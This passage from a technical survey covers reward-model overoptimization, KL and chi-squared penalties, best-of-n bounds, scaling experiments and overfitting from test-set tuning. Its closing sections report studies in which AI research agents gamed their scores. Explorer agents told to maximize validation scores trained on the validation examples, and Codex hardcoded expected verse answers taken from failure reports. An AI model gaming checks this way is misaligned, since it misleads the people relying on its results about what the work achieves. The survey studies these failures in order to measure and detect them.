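| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
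| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that answers in a single step. In that experiment, the reference policy scored 16.37 on a larger reward model that served as the true objective, and unpenalized training reduced the score to 9.16. The score was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, a small difference given the variation between runs. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on occupancy did best. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for staying near the reference policy than for choosing chi-squared over KL. Each penalized result also used the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer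 could not have identified without true scores.

### Coverage

A guarantee relative to the reference policy leaves open how close a designer can get to a really good policy. This depends on *coverage*, or how readily the reference policy already produces what the good policy would produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the coverage of a good policy $\pi^*$ by

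$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. A low $C$ means good coverage. If 5% of the reference policy's answers are correct and $\pi^*$ draws only from those, it makes each of them 20 times as probable, so $C = 20$.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of choosing a response and any attainable $C$ of at least 16, there are a proxy and a true reward for which the method falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. With $C = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.06 points of reward. More computing power can't remove the loss, because the loss comes from not knowing which of the proxy's scores are wrong.

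For best-of-n, they bound the shortfall, up to a constant factor, by

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and $n$ is large enough for the coverage. The part that shrinks with $n$ is the loss from failing to draw a good response. The part that grows is the loss from exploited errors. It follows from Cauchy–Schwarz and the fact that best-of-n makes no response more than $n$ times as probable, so the average of $w^2$ under the reference policy is at most $n$.

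With the best $n$, the bound is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems no $n$ does better. Ignoring constants and coverage, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ would then lead to a loss of 0.01 for best-of-n, ten times the lower limit for all methods.

With a well-chosen $n$, best-of-n matches that limit, up to a logarithmic factor, when $\pi^*$ makes no response much more than $C$ times as probable as under the reference policy. Tasks with only right and wrong answers can meet this condition, since $\pi^*$ can raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Best-of-n can fall well short of the limit when $\pi^*$ makes a few excellent responses far more probable than the reference policy does but still gives them only rarely, because drawing enough candidates to find them also brings in more errors.

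Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a chi-squared penalty of strength $\beta$. For a response with proxy score $s$, the penalized optimum has

$$w = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{s-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (Their definition of the divergence includes an extra factor of 1/2.) The algorithm draws $n$ responses, estimates $\lambda$ from their scores, then goes through candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to $w$.

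The method is pessimistic because it limits how much a high score can raise the probability of a rare response. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no response can become more than 11 times as probable. With a KL penalty of the same strength, $w$ is proportional to $e^{s/\beta}$ and can approach $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Drawing more candidates always strengthens selection in best-of-n, but in InferenceTimePessimism $\beta$ sets that strength, and more candidates only bring the result closer to the penalized optimum. Performance may fall slightly as $n$ grows, but never below a fixed guarantee. With the ideal $\beta$ of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, the shortfall is within a constant factor of the lower limit, but a designer rarely knows $\varepsilon$ or $C$.

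Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and up to 8,192 candidates per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the model's own accuracy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Across three sets of questions and four reward models, the pessimistic method did better in 8 of 12 comparisons, often by less than the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ but did not tune $n$ for best-of-n.

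### Training a reward model for the policy it will produce

If the proxy's errors matter most on the responses the optimized policy produces, developers could train it to be accurate on those responses. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse this idea in a simplified setting. Each response is a list of independent, normally distributed features, and the true reward depends on a single unknown combination of them. A small neural network learns from noisy true scores. The final policy maximizes the learned score minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, called the temperature, so a lower temperature means stronger optimization. The researchers judge the network by how much true reward this policy earns compared with a target policy built from the true reward, rather than by the network's prediction error on the reference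 policy's responses.

Higuchi and colleagues weight each training example by $e^{y/\beta}$, where $y$ is its observed score and $\beta$ is the temperature, so that mistakes on high-reward responses count for more. If the temperature starts too low, the network could concentrate on a few misleading examples before it has found the right combination of features. They prove that a moderate temperature, which need not rise with the number of features, lets a constant fraction of the network's neurons find that combination. Developers can then lower the temperature to fit the reward more closely near its peak.

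But a lower temperature also makes the policy more sensitive to the remaining errors. If the true reward falls off quadratically around its peak, halving the temperature multiplies the part of the bound that comes from limited data by about 2.6. That part shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so offsetting the increase would take about 45 times as many examples. This estimate leaves out a coverage factor, which may also grow. The bound is larger when the weights come from an earlier proxy's scores instead of true ones, because training may then concentrate on responses that the earlier proxy overrates.

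These are upper bounds, so actual losses may grow more slowly. The analysis is purely theoretical and assumes perfect policy optimization and direct scores instead of comparisons. Still, it gives a reason to base the strength of optimization on how well the reward model has learned to score high-reward responses, which its average accuracy on ordinary responses may hardly reflect.

### Does test accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

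Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, which is how often they score the better of two responses higher. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores. For example, basic policy gradient training is 100 times slower with a model that scores bad and good answers 0.50 and 0.51 than with one that scores them 0 and 1. Best-of-n would choose the same responses with either model, since it uses only the order of the scores. With policy gradient training, a less accurate model with larger differences between its scores can therefore produce a better policy in the same time.

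Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing it. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of the preference labels flipped. Each served as the gold reward model with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly.

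The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

The best test depended on the optimization method. Accuracy was more predictive for best-of-n when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared very good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively and so moves the policy to higher-ranked responses, as one would expect from the change-of-distribution argument. Taking test responses from the model they were about to optimize did not consistently help. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only to 0.65 for PPO. This is not very surprising, because those responses came from the model before optimization.

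Shang and colleagues found a weaker relationship. They trained four small language models with each of 13 existing reward models, repeating each run three times, and used a separate reward model as the true objective. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues' reward models varied mainly in the amount of random label noise, while existing reward models also vary in their systematic biases and the scale of their scores.

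Shang and colleagues then stopped counting a wrong ranking as a mistake if the reward model scored every worse response below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to make such responses more common. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Weighting the test examples by how probable the responses were did not consistently help.

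Other researchers have changed what the test measures. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Their accuracy on one benchmark correlated only 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policies, while a score that also checked the reasoning correlated 0.95. But the accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, and also reports that its scores correlate more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO.

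## Experiments with learned reward models

Collecting more data usually reduces overfitting, and experiments show that it also makes a reward model safer to optimize. A larger reward model usually helps too. But the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly. Most of these experiments also use another model's labels in place of human judgement, so they measure how well the reward model reproduces those labels and can't test whether the labels are right.

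### A model in place of human judges

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall takes a very large number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

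Researchers can easily score many responses with the gold model, so they can trace the whole rise and fall of the true objective. But the gold model's scores are sometimes wrong. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose the best of 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its pick from 100 responses was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Its pick from 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer, a sponge.

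The design can also hide overoptimization. If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, a policy that exploits the mistake will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues warn that different reward models' scores may be substantially correlated, and all of theirs used the same architecture. *WebGPT* (2021), an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, used a 175-billion-parameter reward model in a similar role. That model predicted human preferences well for policies that had not been trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Gold-reward experiments often use the gold model to score policies that have had this training, which is a harder task.

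### The 2022 curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

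By these formulas, best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses all its gain at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

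Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A smaller $\beta$ makes the peak higher and later. For example, with $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raise it by about a third. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart, since normally distributed noise alone would not cause it. On this view, a larger proxy is more reliable on responses unlike those in its training data.

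More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers found no formula for the effect of data as simple as the one for proxy size. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data.

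The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The comparison included only these two sizes.

A KL penalty made training settle closer to the reference policy, but it did not increase the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It therefore affected the gold reward much as early stopping does, and the ridge penalty in least squares behaves similarly. The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

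### Five hundred times as much data

Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula for how gold reward depends on the amount of data. Their theorem on information budgets suggests that the highest gold reward a developer can reach grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers divided into 300 pairs. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered all 1,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

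They also tried two variations. In one, they drew each label at random, with the better response more likely to win, which changed about a third of the labels. In the other, they replaced best-of-n with "tilting", which reweights the 8,192 responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

For each setting, they modeled the peak reward as a constant plus a multiple of some function of $M$. The table covers four of the ten settings and gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak reward that the fitted curve accounts for.

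| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\log M}$ ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but are much less decisive between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but showed no clear difference for the smallest proxy, where $\log M$ fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two forms are hard to distinguish because $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost linear in $\log M$ over this range.

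Either way, data have steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. Under this formula, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add 77% as much to the peak reward as the first did, and matching the first gain would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. If $\log M$ is the right formula, 150 million would be enough to match it.

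Excellent responses are rare, so even with a perfect proxy, picking the best of 8,192 responses raises the reward by only about 3.8 standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed. The slow growth therefore doesn't mean that the proxy stays badly wrong. The peak reward depends on both the proxy's remaining errors and how rare better responses are, and the fitted curves do not separate the two.

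Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores on four prompts and found that they weren't normally distributed, although the theorem assumes they are. The formula therefore works somewhat beyond the conditions of its proof. But the fits test only the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly support the advice to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data. The researchers also located each peak using gold scores, which a developer would not have. Since both methods only choose among the reference policy's responses, neither can produce the unfamiliar responses that a policy might reach through long training. The researchers suggest testing policy training and human preferences next.

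### Labels for the policy's own responses

Labelling the new policy's responses should help more than labelling more of the old policy's, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances are additive, the final gold reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round. Going from two rounds to four would then help as much as going from one to two. The formula must fail for very short rounds, since it would otherwise allow unlimited gains.

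*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this approach over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 70 million and 160 million parameters. In each round, the gold model labelled the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences.

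Some of this improvement was due to the source of the data, not just the amount. Reward models trained only on the latest round's labels had no more data than the first reward model, but optimizing them avoided the collapse. Pooling labels from all rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. When training continued from the last optimized policy, a policy that had overoptimized in the second round never recovered, even with new reward models.

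In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to correct the reward model using the old labels, since new ones are expensive. They point out that when a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, the best fit for the old policy's responses is generally not the best fit for the new policy's, even with unlimited data from the old policy. Their method weights each comparison by how much more probable its two responses have become under the new policy, then retrains the reward model and continues optimizing.

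On a summarization task, a separate gold model rated the method's summaries above the reference summaries 74% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a test with a single run of each version, this change alone gave about two-thirds of the improvement. The researchers also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, because extreme weights make the estimates unstable. A comparison that originally had $e^{100}$ times the weight of another would count only about 1.1 times as much after flattening. The language-model results are therefore better evidence for the whole procedure than for the reweighting.

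Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update part of the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input. They report that the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test with an AI judge, rose by 5.2% to 8.0%. Their method uses no new labels. It trains the reward model on pairs of responses, treating the one the model already scores highest as better and the one it scores lowest as worse. If the reward model has put two responses in the wrong order, this training reinforces the mistake.

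### Larger reward models

In early experiments, the accuracy of reward models improved slowly with more data and more parameters. In *WebGPT*, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted accuracy with a sum of two logarithms, with a coefficient for data about twice that for parameters. The pattern was less regular on a different set of comparisons.

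Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, worked at a much larger scale, training reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons. They took pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the one with more net votes as better. The effect of scale depended on the type of test.

| Type of test | Effect of more training data |
| --- | --- |
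| Answers with planted errors, or well-written but irrelevant answers | Test loss fell steadily for models of every size |
| Questions with a known right answer | Test loss fell consistently for the 72B model, on some tests for the 7B model, and on none for the 1.5B model |
| Preferences of crowd workers, experts or GPT-4 | Test loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose |

The first result is encouraging because a policy can exploit a reward model that misses such flaws. The results for known answers show that data and model size aren't interchangeable. More data made the 7B model worse on some of the harder tests.

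Wang and colleagues also tracked how the models learned about length. Early in training, a model chose correctly 82% of the time when the answer with more votes was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose steadily when the shorter answer had more votes and stayed about the same when the longer one did. The votes somewhat favoured longer answers, but the models' scores favoured them more strongly, and this excess tended to shrink with more data and larger models. More data can correct this kind of error because the votes contain counterexamples to the rule that longer is better.

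Enlarging a reward model can also help in training, even when it is already bigger than the policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that give a verdict in words instead of a number. The policies wrote pairs of stories, a reward model picked the better story in each pair, and training made that story more probable. The researchers rated the policies by having a 32-billion-parameter gold model compare their stories. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and reward models that gave only a verdict, the ratings rose with the size of the reward model up to 14 billion parameters, the largest they tried.

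More accurate reward models did not always produce better policies, however. At every size, reward models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test than those that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only model reached a higher peak, although only five of the differences were clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The two types of reward model also had different training, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Among successive versions of one reasoning model, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. This fits the earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that accuracy only loosely predicts the results of optimization.

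### Errors in the judgements themselves

Collecting more data doesn't remove a consistent bias in the labels. Gold-reward experiments can't detect such a bias because they treat the gold model's judgements as the truth. AI-generated labels have this kind of bias too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that they carry over the blind spots of the model that produced them.

Wang and colleagues found that whether more training data helps can depend on which test is used. They used their reward models to choose the best of 256 responses from a chatbot, and two automated tests then rated the choices. As the training data increased, the reward models chose shorter answers. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, the 72B reward model's choices kept improving up to about 10 million comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where longer answers score much higher unless researchers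 correct for length, they scored highest at about 600,000. Collecting more votes from StackExchange can't show which test is closer to what users need.

There is a similar reason to doubt Raychev and colleagues' gold model. They trained it on stories from Reddit, and on new pairs of stories it picked the one with more votes 79% of the time. People wrote all of these stories, so the test did not measure the model's accuracy on stories from an optimized policy. For one of the most successful combinations of policy and reward model, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak had the same opening line. The gold model compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalize this repetition.

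The gold model was also a verdict-only model from the same family as the reward models, so it may have shared some of the verdict-only models' preferences. Raychev and colleagues therefore used a different model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split, but it came from the same family too. The advantage in the main experiment could reflect either better stories or shared preferences, and telling these apart would require human ratings, which the researchers did not collect.

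## Experiments on tuning against a test set

Choosing between models by their test scores usually inflates the winning score only slightly. AI agents that see only the scores also overfit very little, but the same agents can overfit badly if they can read the examples behind the scores and are told to maximize the scores. In most of these experiments, the proxy's only flaw is that it comes from a finite sample, so they isolate estimation error better than experiments with reward models do.

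### Choosing settings by test score

Textbooks tell developers not to use the test set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that they fix before training. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much developers gain by breaking this rule. They used CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of synthetic signals called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks (CoLA, MRPC and RTE). On each benchmark they tested eight architectures, with 30 runs per architecture. For each run, they drew a new split of the data and trained 30 models with random hyperparameters, making 36,000 models in total. They then picked two winners from each run's 30 models, one by validation score and one by test score.

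The gain from test tuning is the test-tuned model's test accuracy minus the validation-tuned model's. The validation and test sets were the same size, so the two models have the same true accuracy on average. The average gain is therefore entirely due to chance, and the bound for a fixed list of 30 models applies to it. The table gives gains, noise and bounds in percentage points, with ranges over the eight architectures. Noise is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy across runs.

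| Benchmark | Test examples | Runs with no gain | Average gain | Noise | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48% | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 1.2 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41% | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 4.8 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20% | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 3.1 |
| MRPC | 750 | 13% | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 4.8 |
| RTE | 509 | 26% | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 5.8 |

The average gain from test tuning was smaller than the noise for 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and for 15 of the 16 on the other two benchmarks. When there was no gain, it was nearly always because both rules had picked the same model. For one architecture, Fregonara and colleagues also tried 100 configurations per run and larger data sets, and 53% of runs still showed no gain.

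They report a statistically significant advantage for test tuning in all 40 combinations. But the gain can never be negative, so it passes their significance test once about four of the 30 runs show any gain. The size of the gain is more informative. If 30 models with 94% accuracy were equally good and made independent mistakes, the best CIFAR-10 test score would be about 0.46 points too high. The actual gains were less than half that, because some configurations really are better than others and models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes.

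Test tuning also barely changed the rankings. The order of the architectures stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two only one pair with nearly equal scores swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should report test tuning openly. However, the rankings stay stable only if everyone tunes the same way. By the paper's averages, the second-placed architecture would have come first on MNIST-1D, MRPC and RTE if it alone had been tuned on the test set.

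Random search is also a weak way to exploit a test set, as the researchers acknowledge, because it doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next. When the researchers trained models directly on the test examples, every architecture reached 98.9% to 100% accuracy. Test tuning closed at most 9.6% of the gap to that level.

### When more tuning makes a model worse

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean that the search picked a worse model. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured this second problem. Let $f_t$ be the model with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and $T$ its true loss. They define

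$$\text{overtuning} = T(f_t) - \min_{s \le t} T(f_s),$$

which is how much worse the current winner is than the best earlier winner. Any positive value means that the search went on improving the proxy at the expense of the true objective. To compare different problems, they divide it by the largest improvement over the first model, $T(f_1) - \min_s T(f_s)$. If tuning cuts the error from 20% to 15% and then ends at 16%, the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final model is worse than the first one.

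Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had hardly improved the test score. About 60% of the rest showed no overtuning, and about 10% had an overtuning value above 1, meaning that they ended with a model worse than the first. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of runs ended with a model worse than the first. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the lowest of several noisy test errors tends to be too low.

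They then modelled 14,400 runs of 500 configurations each. Overtuning was less common with more data and with repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many splits. It was more common with flexible models and with longer searches, though the effect of search length levelled off. Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration, overtuned slightly more often than random search but by a smaller amount, so using earlier scores did not make the search more harmful overall. A rule for stopping early helped only a little, perhaps because it sometimes ended the search too soon to find a better model.

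### Research agents and short descriptions

An AI research agent can adapt much more freely than these search algorithms, since it reads its scores and rewrites its own code. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested whether such agents overfit. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight data sets, which included census records, images, text and human preferences. An "explorer" agent edited training code and submitted models for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only their validation scores. Whenever it set a new record, a second agent summarized its strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A "reproducer" then had to train a model from that summary and the training data, without the explorer's code or access to the validation set.

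The reasoning behind this design is that a short message can't carry much information about the accidents of a validation set. As in the proof for the Ladder, $|\mathcal M|$ possible messages lead to at most $|\mathcal M|$ possible models, so the bound for a fixed list applies. With $n$ validation examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, every model's validation score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

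of its expected score on fresh data. But 32 tokens allow an enormous number of messages. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 95% confidence, the margin is about 6 percentage points for 50,000 validation examples and 20 for 5,000. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's, and like the other bounds on overfitting it doesn't cover systematic errors in the proxy.

The experimental results are more reassuring than the bound. The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight data sets. Reproducers given summaries of either 32 or 64 tokens matched the explorer at 38 of 41 record-setting checkpoints. With a blank summary, they did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the summaries conveyed real improvements. In one language-modelling run, a strategy with about 30 unusual choices could be compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8.

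A score counted as a match if it was no more than 5% below the explorer's, which is 4.7 points for a classifier with 94% accuracy. Overfitting as slight as what Fregonara and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 would be well within that margin.

### One bit per experiment

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each model's validation score beat the previous best, a one-bit version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. On all eight data sets, explorers with this feedback did as well on holdout data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better.

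One-bit feedback also gives a useful guarantee for the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the history up to improvement $j$ depends only on which of the other 49 submissions were the remaining $j-1$ improvements. There are $N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}$ possibilities. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the seven checkpoints gives a margin of

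$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{0.05}{7}.$$

With 5,000 validation examples, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh, when there are about 14 million possible histories. Accuracies far from 50% vary less by chance, and a more precise calculation that accounts for this gives margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points for the five classification data sets. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points. If the intervals for an early and a late model don't overlap, the improvement is almost certainly real.

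### The same agents with access to the examples

Bertran and colleagues then set out to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximize validation performance by any means and let them read the validation examples and labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. The explorers had found that the best strategy was to train on the validation data, either directly or mixed with the training set.

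Reproducers with 128-token summaries could not match the explorer at any of these 38 checkpoints. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64, so treating failure to reproduce as a sign of overfitting would identify every case, with some false positives. This is a fairly easy test, because a reproducer that never sees the validation data is unlikely to repeat a gain that came from training on them. The result shows that reproduction can detect blatant exploitation, but not that it would detect subtler overuse of a benchmark.

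The incentive and the access changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. For five of the eight data sets, the researchers also used smaller validation sets (in one case 200 examples instead of 5,000), and they added wrong labels to two of those five. Still, every exploit depended on having the examples.

Agents may exploit such access even without aggressive instructions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write software to find Quran verses in noisy speech transcripts. There was no holdout, and the report on each failed example included the expected answer. In each of three runs, Codex's final program contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers, and one looked up the answer to a particular garbled transcript. Claude Code's programs contained none, although both agents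 had the same instructions.

The researchers then added a holdout, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from the reports and isolated the runs from each other. The hardcoding stopped, but they made all four changes at once, so the result doesn't show which ones were necessary. Codex still had lower errors on its training examples than Claude Code, but this didn't appear to harm its performance on the main task. On new recordings, Codex's average error in identifying and separating verses was 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude Code. One Codex run got a much worse overall score because it mistook a recording of something else for a recitation.

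### Agents that design their own validation

In MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions, agents train models, choose one to submit and receive a score on a hidden test set. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, calculated that agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they chose their submission by its test score instead of its validation score. They called this systematic overfitting. But choosing by test score also favors models that scored well on the test set by luck, as it did for Fregonara and colleagues, so some gap would appear even if the search had not overfitted.

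*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, points to a different cause. In the earlier setup, agents split the data as they liked and reported their own validation scores, so a lucky split or a bug could make a poor model look like the best one. The study compared this setup with one that scored every model on the same hidden labels and kept another set of examples for the final choice. The table gives the agents' average percentile rank among human competitors.

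| Validation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designed and reported by the agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

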